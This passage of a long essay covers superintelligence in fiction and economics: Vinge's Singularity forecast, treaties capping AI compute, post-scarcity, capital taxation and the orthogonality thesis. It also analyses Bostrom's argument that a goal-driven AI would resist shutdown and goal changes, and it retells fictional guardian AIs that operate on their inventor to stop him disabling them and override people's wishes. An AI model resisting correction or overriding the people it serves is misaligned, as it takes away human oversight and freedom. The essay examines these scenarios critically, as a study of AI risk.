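If *g* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, the machine should behave well as long as it sees more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a meeting. The Blight's defeat fits this reasoning, since something existed that could overpower it. But the stronger mind would have to know how the machine had behaved and be willing to act on it. A machine confident that nothing stronger exists would have no such reason to behave well. Good's rule might also work for a mind that simply thinks the rule is fair, though this depends on whether intelligence brings benevolence.

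Vinge suggested a second kind of rule, based on bandwidth, the rate at which minds exchange information. Ordinary ideas of good and evil assume separate minds connected by slow links such as speech. If two minds could share thoughts almost as quickly as each thinks, it would be hard to say where one ended and the other began. The novel's Tines, who live on the planet where the children land, illustrate this. Each looks like a dog and is about as intelligent as one, but a pack of four or more forms a single person. Anyone writing a rule that Tines must not harm others would have to decide whether "others" meant members or packs.

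### The thirty-year forecast in 2026

In his essay, Vinge believed people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by March 2023, and he was wrong. The essay's outer limit of 2030 is still open in October 2026, although he told McCauley in 2009 that he wished to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war. He also told Gizmodo, in *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, that the Singularity would be "very obvious". People still disagree about how close AI is to general human ability, so by his own test it hasn't happened.

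The wait alone should lower confidence in the forecast somewhat. Suppose a reader in 1993 gave the event a 5% chance of coming before 2005, a 90% chance spread evenly over the twenty-six years from 2005 to 2030, and a 5% chance of coming later or never. If it still hasn't come by the end of 2026, four of those twenty-six years remain:

Chance left for 2027–2030: 90% × 4 ÷ 26 ≈ 13.8%

Chance that it comes by the end of 2030: 13.8 ÷ (13.8 + 5) ≈ 73%

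In 2005 the same reader would have put this chance at about 95%. The calculation uses invented figures and ignores everything people have learned about AI since 1993, which matters more than how much time has passed.

Much of that evidence favours Vinge. He expected hardware improvements to level off early in the century if the Singularity was not coming. The speed of individual processors did level off in the mid-2000s, but total computing power kept growing because engineers ran many processors at once. He also expected machines to take over increasingly skilled work, and AI systems now do programming and mathematics that used to require specialists. He imagined researchers protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters", which fairly describes how modern AI systems are trained.

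Vinge was less successful at predicting which route would lead to superhuman intelligence. In 2009 he told McCauley that pure AI had been "in eclipse", while networks of small computers inside everyday objects were doing very well. Pure AI has since made the most dramatic progress. But the routes overlap, as he said they would. Language models learned from text that enormous numbers of people had put online, so the Internet he admired contributed to their development.

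Vinge's early forecast deserves respect for holding up this well, especially since he made it when most AI research was going badly. Its success supports his views on timing more than his views on consequences, because nobody has yet been able to check whether the human era ends shortly afterwards.

### A limit that people would have to make

The obvious objection to the novel's view of coexistence is that our universe has no known Zones. The usual reply is that governments could create an artificial Slow Zone by agreeing to limit the computing power anyone may use to develop AI, or to ban the development of AI beyond a certain level of ability.

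The Zones have advantages over a treaty because they apply to everybody, nobody can cheat, and they work without anyone having to understand the machines. They also limit thought itself, whereas a cap on computing limits only one of the things thought requires. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a fixed cap would allow abilities that would have needed about a thousand times (2^10) as much computing at the start. Governments would have to halve the cap every year to hold abilities at the same level.

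Vinge's argument about competition is the more serious problem. Suppose a country gains *G* by breaking the agreement undetected and loses *L* if the others catch it, with probability *q*. It does better to comply when

*q* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 5, the others must catch at least two cheats in three. If *G* rises to 100, they must catch more than 95%. Vinge believed *G* was huge, in which case only excellent inspection or very severe penalties would be enough. Inspection is at least possible for the largest projects, because they need specialised chips from a few manufacturers, big buildings and a lot of electricity. Inspection would become much harder if small projects could achieve the same results.

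But *G* is not always large, because someone who wakes a Blight gains nothing from being first. If every government believed that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy its maker along with everyone else, none would have a reason to break the agreement, and Vinge's claim that progress would continue in spite of deadly fear would need another explanation. Perhaps the best one is that people disagree. Even if nearly everyone were convinced of the danger, the limit would fail if one capable group thought its own precautions were good enough. Straumli Realm was one civilisation among a vast number, and the rest had no say in its experiment.

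Nuclear weapons are a partly encouraging precedent for restricting AI. They offer an obvious military advantage and the basic science is eighty years old, yet only nine countries have them. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies helped persuade others to go without, so Vinge was wrong to suggest that restrictions only change who gets a technology first. But nine countries with superintelligent AI would still be far too many if a single failure could release something like the Blight.

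Someone would also have to enforce any limit. A government that inspected everyone else's computers while keeping better ones for itself would be in a position like that of whoever controls the Zones. Other countries could reduce this risk by inspecting that government in turn, whereas the people of the Beyond could not inspect a Power.

The harm done by a limit on machine intelligence would depend greatly on when it was imposed. The Countermeasure killed trillions because it struck societies whose air, food and medicine already depended on machines that could not work in the Slow Zone. If those societies had only ever used slow technology, the same boundary would not have harmed them. People on Earth could therefore accept a limit with the least harm before they came to rely on what it forbids, but they would then have little evidence that they needed it.

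## Who owns the abundance, and what stays scarce

Even if people kept machine intelligence within limits, somebody would still own the machines. In *Trekonomics* (2016), a book about the economy of the television series *Star Trek*, Manu Saadia concluded that post-scarcity is less a matter of wealth than "an organizational option for society". On this view, machines make plenty possible, but laws and politics determine who gets it. In Charles Stross's darker novel *Accelerando* (2005), companies run by machines outcompete people, and the economy keeps growing without them.

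### One machine, two sets of rules

In *Star Trek*'s twenty-fourth century, a device called the replicator makes meals and other objects on request. Saadia treats it as a metaphor for automation and the end point of the industrial revolution. The United Federation of Planets, which includes Earth, makes replicators and their products a public good, so people there don't need money. The Ferengi, a species of traders, also have replicators but charge for using them. Both societies have the same machine, so the difference must come from their rules. Over the course of *Deep Space Nine*, one of the later series, the Ferengi become something like social democrats without needing a new invention.

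Screenwriters made up both societies, but similar pairs exist in real life. Copying a scientific article costs almost nothing, yet many publishers charge for access, while Wikipedia is free to everyone. The publishers have a reason to charge, because somebody has to pay for the first copy. If machines did the research and writing almost as cheaply as the copying, that reason would mostly disappear, but the owners would still have the right to charge and could keep doing so.

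Saadia's claim doesn't hold for very poor societies. A medieval kingdom that divided its grain perfectly would still have gone hungry after a bad harvest. The world now produces about $14,000 of goods and services per person each year, which is enough to feed everybody, yet hundreds of millions of people are still undernourished. The usual objection to equal shares is that people would work less if they couldn't keep what they earned. This objection would be much weaker in a fully automated economy, where output hardly depends on anyone's effort.

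### How Economics 2.0 leaves people behind

Manfred Macx, the first hero of *Accelerando*, would agree with Saadia. He practises "agalmics", which Robert Levin defined as the study and practice of producing and allocating goods that aren't scarce. Levin's example was free software, where a programmer who gives a program away gains users who report its faults. Manfred patents his ideas and signs the rights over to a foundation. He also designs a network of unstaffed companies that could plan an economy better than a market, much as Banks hoped intelligent planning would. He tells his wife that allocating resources will stop being a problem within a decade.

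He is badly wrong. By the 2070s, a set of algorithms called Economics 2.0 has made capitalism obsolete, as Marszalski (2021) explains in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*. Its software agents exchange bids and requests to allocate energy and computing power far more efficiently than people can. Under capitalism, a worker who lost a job to a machine could try to retrain, but Manfred's grandson Sirhan says that retraining for Economics 2.0 is about as hard as retraining as a seagull.

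In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, some people copy their minds into computers to think faster and duplicate themselves, but they still fall behind because they think like humans. To take full advantage of Economics 2.0, a person has to add so many extensions that a log of bids and transactions replaces their stream of consciousness. The result is an excellent competitor but no longer a conscious human being, so it can't enjoy the profits.

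The economy keeps growing anyway. Its machines take planets apart to make more computers, and many of the remaining people live in floating cities in Saturn's atmosphere. In a 2013 blog post, Stross compared humanity in the novel to the dodo, calling it "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource".

Debts in the novel keep growing whatever happens to the people who owe them. Manfred's daughter Amber returns from a space voyage that lasted about 28 years by the clocks at home. Another version of her stayed behind and went bankrupt, and the law makes Amber liable for the debts, with compound interest. At an illustrative 20% a year, each dollar owed would have grown to about $165. One of her fellow travellers, the Slug, is a self-aware financial scam disguised as an animal to hide from its creditors.

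The least certain step in this story is legal, because faster software only makes its owners richer unless it can own things itself. Marszalski points out that Stross imagines programs sentient enough to be entitled to property. Even if programs couldn't own property, companies might end up with no human owners. If company A owned all of company B, and B owned all of A, no person would have a claim to the profits of either. British law generally stops a subsidiary from owning shares in its parent, which prevents the simplest version of this arrangement. If every company had to have human shareholders who could take its profits or close it down, Economics 2.0 would make those shareholders extremely rich, but everyone else would still need another source of income.

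### Musk's cheques

In July 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and admires Banks's novels, made a forecast much like Manfred's. He told The Economist, in *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, that within ten years robots would help bring such "amazing abundance" that money would become meaningless. Machines would do most jobs, and large-scale redistribution might be needed to give everyone a "universal high income". Musk said he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", but he thought governments should simply "issue people cheques" because he expected money to stop mattering.

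The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, objected that creating money without new revenue causes inflation. Musk replied that the money supply can grow without inflation as long as the supply of goods and services grows faster, and that falling prices would be the real problem. This exchange appears in Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026), a summary the Italian newspaper wrote and translated with AI, so Musk's exact words may have been different.

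His reply is consistent with a standard equation in economics:

money × speed of circulation = prices × output

If money circulates at a steady speed and output rises tenfold, the amount of money can also rise tenfold without changing prices. If money rises only fivefold, prices halve. But cheques that arrive before the robots have made the extra goods would push prices up, as Beddoes said.

A government that wants stable prices can print only enough money to match growth. Suppose the stock of money always equals one year's output. If output rises tenfold in ten years, it grows by about 26% a year, and newly printed money can buy about a fifth of each year's output. Paid out to everybody, that would be a generous income. But if growth then slowed to 3%, new money could buy only about 3% of output, and the government would have to tax somebody, most obviously the owners of the machines, to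 keep the payments as large as before.

Musk's remedy also conflicts with his forecast, since a cheque is useful only if money still buys something. If people believed that money would be meaningless by 2036, they would hurry to spend it, and prices would rise. Il Foglio adds that his account skips the transition, in which wealth and power would concentrate in the companies that own the models, chips and robots. Musk owns large stakes in several such companies.

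### Five houses for a hundred households

Money, or something like it, would remain useful as long as people wanted things that machines couldn't make more of. These include positional goods, whose value depends on others not having them, such as rank or the best view in a city. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in the 1970s to explain why economic growth often disappoints people.

Suppose that 100 households all want to rent one of five seafront houses. Their yearly incomes run from $1,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, and each household will pay up to 30% of its income. The five richest get the houses, at a rent just high enough to outbid the sixth richest:

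30% × $95,000 = $28,500

Now everybody's income rises tenfold:

30% × $950,000 = $285,000

The rent has also risen tenfold, and the same 95 households still go without a house by the sea. They are much better off in other ways, because even the poorest can buy ten times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed.

Cheap goods could even make the bidding fiercer. If food, clothes and travel cost almost nothing, households might offer 80% of their income for the view instead of 30%. The rent would then be $760,000, nearly twenty-seven times the original. If incomes were equal, every household would make the same bid, and 95 would still miss out. The town could make the result fairer by having households take turns, with each getting one year by the sea in every twenty.

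Banks's citizens face this problem in *Look to Windward*, when a concert has too few seats. They trade such large favours for tickets that they come close to reinventing money. The Culture can mostly solve the housing problem, because an Orbital can have far more coastline than Earth, but it can't fit everybody into the same hall on the same night. The Federation has a similar limit, since replicators can't make more than one person captain of the *Enterprise*. Saadia describes its people as working for reputation and respect, which they can compete for as hard as others do for money.

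Land will stay scarce too, although much of it is cheap today. Trammell and Patel (2025) calculated in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture. Most of a typical house's value comes from the building or from having other people nearby. They thought quadrillionaires might bid up the world's most beautiful beach but would have no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City. If solar panels and robot factories started to fill the world, however, people would be competing with the factories for space, and land in general could become much more valuable.

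The sunlight that reaches Earth carries nearly nine thousand times as much energy as people use now. But if energy use grew by 10% a year, people and their machines would need all of it in less than a century. Growth would then make energy scarce, unless industry moved into space.

Attention has a stricter limit, because machines can't add hours to anyone's day. Suppose 100 people each write one book a year and read ten, so the average book has ten readers. If AI helps each of them write ten books a year, and they still read ten, the average book has one reader.

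Political power is even harder to multiply. An economy a thousand times larger doesn't give anyone a larger share of the votes. Musk holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, so the other shareholders together hold less than 20%, however much the company is worth. Whoever controls the government can also change the rules for sharing everything else, which makes political power especially important to Saadia's argument.

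### Higher wages and a smaller share

Economists studying automation distinguish between wages and labour's share of income. As with relative disempowerment, workers can earn higher wages while a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets).

Something like this could already be happening on a much smaller scale. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of income in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower it again but raise average wages. Its model assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output. The labour share that gives the highest wages then depends only on capital per worker. Wages in some sectors could still fall, and inequality would rise because a small part of the population owns most of the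 capital.

Much depends on how easily firms can swap workers for AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to AI and firms respond by using 20% more AI relative to labour, *σ* is about 2. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds two thresholds. More AI lowers labour's share if *σ* is above 1, but it lowers wages only if *σ* is above 1 ÷ *α*, where *α* is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If *α* is one-third, the second threshold is 3:

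| *σ* | Effect of more AI on wages | Effect on labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Rise | Rises |
| Between 1 and 3 | Rise | Falls |
| Above 3 | Fall | Falls |

The paper's main estimate belongs in the middle row, where wages rise because AI also makes the remaining human work more productive. In the bottom row, AI replaces workers so easily that this benefit is too small to make up for the competition.

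Public services could slow the fall in labour's share of income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) treats the economy-wide share as an average of a private sector and a more labour-intensive public one. If labour receives 50% of income in the private sector and 80% in public services, and public services make up a fifth of the economy, the overall share is 56%. If automation then cuts the private share to 40% but public services grow to two-fifths of the economy, the overall share stays at 56%. This works only if jobs such as teaching and nursing continue to need people, and if the government can raise enough tax to pay them.

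### The argument over full automation

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered what would happen if labour stopped being necessary. Their essay builds on the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily substituted for labour, at least in the United States.

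Full automation would end this correction. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute. Robots would remain useful as they multiplied, because they wouldn't need people to operate them. Capital's share of income would approach 100%, though wages could still be very high in absolute terms.

The distribution of income would then follow the distribution of capital, which is far more unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everybody has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies, Trammell and Patel put it at more than 0.9, since the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of these shares and the poorer half own 1%. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies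 are private, so most people can't invest in them directly.

Small differences in saving would also add up. Suppose that two funds start with the same amount. One earns 10% a year and reinvests everything, while the other earns 8% and spends half of it:

First fund after a century: 1.10^100 ≈ 13,800 times its starting value

Second fund after a century: 1.04^100 ≈ 50 times its starting value

The second fund's owners are fifty times richer than their great-grandparents, but they own less than 0.4% of the combined wealth. Families and countries could no longer catch up by working hard. Poor countries have grown quickly by giving their workers better equipment, but this would no longer be an advantage if production didn't need workers. Selling natural resources would help some of them, but payments for those resources make up only about 5% of world income.

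Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100%. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on the next machine always stays high enough for people to keep investing. Investors want perhaps 3% a year for waiting. They must also cover the value their machines lose, which Albrecht thinks could be 30% a year for advanced AI hardware, because newer models quickly make it obsolete. The next machine would therefore have to return 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, and labour might keep 20% or 40% of income.

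Albrecht is right that the rapid progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's machines worth less. But his 30% depreciation estimate describes today's computer chips, and machines in a mature robot economy might improve more slowly and lose less value each year. A labour share of 20% would also be little comfort to people who own no capital and whose work is no longer in demand.

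### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They admit that the tax would slow growth by discouraging saving, since growth in their world comes from reinvested profits. Capital could also leave any country that taxed it. At returns of 5%, an investor who put all new profits into a lower-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the higher-tax one. At returns of 100%, it would take only a year. Robot factories could also move to international waters or into space.

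Albrecht argues that even a perfectly enforced worldwide tax would hurt workers, because savers could respond by spending more and building fewer machines. With less capital to work with, people would produce less and earn less. He is describing a period in which wages still matter, however. Suppose that a 20% tax on capital income lowers wages by 10%, and ignore any other loss of output:

| | Wages | Capital income | Tax raised | Wages lost |
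|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's economy | 60 | 40 | 8 | 6 |
| Nearly full automation | 5 | 95 | 19 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the tax raises barely more than it costs workers. In the second, it raises enough for the government to replace their lost wages many times over. The tax could therefore be a poor idea during the transition but a good one later.

Albrecht mentions taxes on land or consumption as alternatives. Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is currently about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but they object that it would still let ownership concentrate, and political power with it.

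None of these taxes would necessarily stop firms from replacing people. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because each ignores the customers that other firms lose when it lays people off. Suppose a firm earns 100 with workers and 110 with machines. A 40% tax on profits leaves it with 60 or 66, so it still chooses the machines. A basic income could support the people who lost their jobs, but it wouldn't change the firm's choice either, because it would raise the firm's sales whichever it chose. A levy of 15 on the machines would change the choice by cutting 110 to 95. The model leaves out Albrecht's savers, who would invest less if the tax on profits were too high.

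In *Dos Capital*, his response to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One such assumption is that people will go on owning the capital. A commenter on the essay who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* thought AIs would probably end up with it instead, because rapid change would create new kinds of capital and AIs would know better than human investors which ones to buy. This is close to what happens in *Accelerando*. For AIs to end up with the capital, the law would have to let them own property, or human owners would have to give them so much control that legal ownership hardly mattered.

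Trammell and Patel also assume that democracy could survive without workers' economic power. They suggest ordinary people might still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say. The commenter replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a government that runs on machines, and that such a government would have a reason to reduce a population it feared. The reply is persuasive. Power based on threats would endanger everybody and give the authorities an excuse for constant surveillance.

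Alaska has tried a gentler way of sharing wealth that doesn't come from most people's work. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's highest court upheld his decision. Residents had no individual right to the full amount, but in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore it.

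## Would superintelligent machines want to look after people?

Tax and property laws can share out what machines produce only if the machines obey them. A superintelligence able to ignore the law would provide for people only if it wanted to. Banks suggested that it would want company because a universe without variety would bore it. But the builders of his fictional AIs also gave them suitable motives, and real developers would have to find a way to do the same.

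### A universe of copies

In his essay, Banks saw no point in an AI civilisation filling the galaxy with itself. It could do so by building a von Neumann machine, which copies itself, as do its copies, until they have used up everything else, but he asked "where is the fun in that?" He thought an AI would find the plan mad and, worse, boring, because interest comes from turning the unknown into the known, and a universe of identical machines would leave nothing to find out.

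This argument gives a machine a reason to keep some variety in the universe, but it protects people only if they are part of the variety the machine cares about. It also assumes that the machine can get bored. A chess program doesn't get bored, even after a million games, because nothing in it makes repetition unpleasant.

The AIs in Banks's Culture want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and they enjoy their own thinking, because the AIs that design them give them these motives. Banks admitted that self-copying machines still appear in his galaxy now and then, probably by accident. He expected more rounded minds to stop them before long by altering their software a little and trying to make friends. So even in Banks's galaxy, a machine can spread between the stars without ever getting bored, and other minds have to stop it.

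In "A Few Notes on the Culture", Banks wrote that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, and that careful design of their software might make cooperation more likely. Even in the Culture, a few AIs turn out badly and are redesigned, given a limited role or exiled. The essay therefore doesn't support the common reading that the Culture's Minds are kind through intelligence alone.

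The motives in the essay don't include fondness for people, but the novel *Look to Windward* gives a reason for it. As Fetlińska explains, it would be foolish to build a mind greater than your own that loathed you, so the Culture's AIs keep something of the character of the species that first made them. Other civilisations tried to build "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values. These AIs weren't hostile, but they had no reason to stay, and almost at once they left the material world.

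*Excession* weakens the boredom argument further. In their spare time, Minds invent universes with different physical laws and play in them, a pastime they call Infinite Fun. Minds who wanted only novelty could find far more of it there than in human company. In a passage that Fetlińska quotes, one ship, the *Sleeper Service*, gives a different reason for its interest in people. It says that anyone whose duties, like its own, include talking to passengers and empathising with them soon becomes fascinated by people. It keeps in touch with its favourites after they leave and gossips with other ships about their careers and love affairs.

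A Mind can be fond of people and still meddle in their lives. The *Sleeper Service* blames itself for the end of a couple's relationship forty years earlier. When other Minds need its help in a galactic emergency, it demands that they bring the man aboard first. The woman says she doesn't want to see him, and the ship's human-shaped representative protests that it brought him all this way just for her.

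### Musk's curious machine

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making its systems as curious and truthful as possible. According to Fortune (2023), he reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and that people were probably more interesting than all the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined. NBC San Diego reported that he preferred this approach to explicitly programming morality into AI, because doing so would require judgment calls.

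Musk developed the argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that eliminating humanity would free only enough material to slightly increase the number of robots, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity developed. He has a point about how little the AI would gain. Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. But until it had factories in space, it would depend on Earth for nearly all its resources.

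Patel objected that being more interesting than rocks isn't enough, because the AI could turn people into something more interesting still. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be dull, but Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar objection in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI that valued fascination would probably have better options than humans.

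They also doubt that a superintelligence would feel curiosity. Chess programs win without the dedication that helps human players, and an AI could similarly run experiments because the results were useful, without enjoying the work. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another page on the site, rejects the broader idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must value novelty or feel empathy.

Even a curious machine might not be kind. Scientists find smallpox interesting enough to keep samples of it in two laboratories, but they have no wish to see it flourish. A machine interested in people might also need very few of them. By one standard measure of genetic variety, a random sample of *n* people preserves on average this share of the whole population's variety:

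1 − 1 ÷ (2*n*)

Fifty people would preserve 99% of human genetic diversity, by a measure that gives little weight to rare genes and none to languages or customs. A superintelligence curious about those too would want more than fifty, but it could satisfy its curiosity with far fewer than the eight billion people alive now. It might also learn more by experimenting on them than by leaving them free. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to xAI's plan on the grounds that healthy, free and happy people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

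Musk also emphasized truth-seeking, arguing that nobody can discover new physics while deluded. Patel answered that Soviet and Nazi scientists made discoveries too. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system needn't believe in it. Many didn't, but Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won Nobel Prizes in physics, became fervent Nazis. They also attacked Einstein's relativity as "Jewish physics". This slightly supports Musk's argument, because it suggests that some cruelty depends on false beliefs that an honest search for truth might correct. But truth-seeking would not correct indifference, because a machine can know everything about people without caring what happens to them.

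Musk accepted that his argument offered only probabilities and that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, to care about expanding human consciousness. So he, like Banks, doesn't rely on curiosity alone. But deciding what else Grok should care about is the kind of judgment call he had hoped to avoid.

### Whether intelligence brings good aims

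The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and gave the example of a superintelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Someone can be extremely good at all of these and still pursue a pointless or terrible goal.

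Bostrom thought we find it hard to believe that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal because the minds we know are so alike. Even the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different, are nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple machine might have no room for a complicated goal, and a clever machine whose goal was to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

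Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right, and that anyone who fully understands this will care about it. Bostrom answered that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be highly skilled at planning his life so that all his suffering falls on Tuesdays.

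Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a subtler objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argued that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that outwits humanity at everything would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about whether its goals are worth having. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means only skill in pursuing goals.

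This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would count sand for ever without questioning that goal. But a machine that examined its goals would have to judge them by values it already had. Parents can ask whether they should love their children, and nearly all of them go on loving them. If the machine did change its goals, the new ones could be even further from ours. The same kind of reflection might also lead a well-designed Mind to stop caring for people.

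The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it is compatible with both Banks's Minds and Vinge's Blight, and it doesn't imply that a hostile superintelligence is likely. Bostrom accepted that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that valued human welfare, though he thought it would probably be easier to build one that valued only calculating the digits of pi.

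### Why a harmless goal could be dangerous

Bostrom argued that even a machine with a single, harmless-sounding goal, such as calculating pi, would try to survive, since it could calculate nothing if somebody turned it off. It would resist changes to its goal, because a future version with a different goal would produce fewer digits. It would also seek better technology and more resources, including any that people were using. He called this instrumental convergence, because machines with very different goals would seek many of the same things as means to those goals.

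Even a modest goal might not limit what a machine takes. Bostrom imagined one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose that after its first count there is a 1% chance that it has made a mistake, and each further check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt:

1% → 0.1% → 0.01% → 0.001% → …

If a machine's goal is to make 32 paperclips and checking its work has no downside, it always has a reason to check again and to collect materials for better measuring equipment. Suppose instead that it counts each check as equally bad as a 0.1% chance of failure. The first check is worth doing because it removes 0.9 percentage points of doubt. The second would remove only 0.09 points, so the machine stops. Similarly, it will leave people alone if it counts harming them as bad enough, but the goal of making 32 paperclips doesn't include avoiding harm to people.

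Bostrom acknowledged that other powerful agents would complicate this reasoning in ways nobody fully understood. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test this reasoning on agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later, but he found no similar tendency to pursue the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

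Gallow's result is a reason not to treat the argument as a proof. But developers don't choose a machine's desires at random. They train AI systems to complete long and difficult tasks, and money, computing power and access to other systems usually make those tasks easier.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that predictions of inevitable power-seeking assume a machine with one narrow goal. He says that real models pick up a vast range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. Culture AIs inherit their makers' character in a similar way. Having many motives doesn't remove the problem, since a machine with a hundred goals can use extra resources for all of them. It would help if the machine inherited the ordinary human reluctance to take things from other people, and kept it as it became more powerful.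 Amodei accepts that some inherited personalities could be paranoid or power-hungry, and he considers misalignment a real risk, though not an inevitable one.

### Two machines that want to help

In two well-known stories, an inventor has succeeded in making a machine that sincerely wants to protect people. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town and offer free service. Their purpose is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Underhill, who sells a rival make of robot, soon finds that they are better than his at everything and that he can't get rid of them.

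The humanoids try to prevent every kind of harm. They won't let people drive, cook or use sharp tools, and they fit the houses with doors that only humanoids can open. They count unhappiness as harm too, and treat it with drugs or brain surgery. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. He built them after a terrible war to protect people from one another, and he made sure that nobody, including himself, could change their instructions. When he tries to destroy the machine that controls them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of having invented them. Underhill assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy, because he knows they will drug him or operate on him if he isn't.

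Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, published online in 2002, gives a similar guardian almost unlimited power. A programmer called Lawrence builds the computer Prime Intellect to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm, and the second requires it to obey humans unless that would break the first. Prime Intellect learns to control matter directly. It cures the sick, then remakes the universe so that nobody can die and everyone can have nearly anything they ask for. The laws give it no reason to spare aliens, because they don't count as human.

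Caroline, a very old woman whom Prime Intellect has made young again, hates this world. She becomes famous for arranging her own gruesome deaths, but Prime Intellect always brings her back. She eventually helps convince the machine that its protection is a kind of harm, and the arrangement collapses.

In both stories, the machine puts people's safety strictly before their wishes. Suppose a walk carries a two-in-a-million chance of death and staying indoors carries one in a million. Such a guardian must keep the person in, however much they want to go out. Its order to obey people would apply only if the two choices were equally safe, which almost never happens.

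A guardian that weighed safety against other things would act differently. Say the person values the walk at 1 and their own life at 100,000:

Cost of the extra risk: 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1

The person values the walk at ten times the expected loss from the risk of dying on it. But if the guardian decides that the person's life is worth ten million, the expected loss rises to 10, which is more than the walk is worth, and the guardian keeps the person in. People therefore remain free only if the machine uses their own values, including those it considers mistaken.

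Prime Intellect can allow much more than the humanoids, including the use of knives, because it can heal any injury. As a protective machine becomes more capable, fewer wishes conflict with safety, and life under it may look freer. But Prime Intellect still won't let people die or give up its protection, the two choices that would put them beyond its help.

The Culture's Minds usually let people live by their own values. In *Look to Windward*, some citizens go rafting on lava without a backup of their minds to restore them if they die. Banks wrote that people in the Culture can choose to be immortal, but that most die after three and a half to four centuries and regard death as part of life. A Mind that cared only about keeping people alive could not accept this, so Banks's utopia depends on the Minds wanting people to be free as well as safe.

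### Training a character

Modern developers don't give language models a short list of laws to obey literally. Anthropic trains its model Claude with a document it calls a constitution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes it as mostly principles and explanations, which encourage Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful kind of person. He compares it to a letter from a dead parent that a child opens on growing up. Anthropic hopes that good character will help the model in situations that no rule covers. In January 2026, Amodei said a feasible goal for the year was that Claude would almost never go against the spirit of its constitution.

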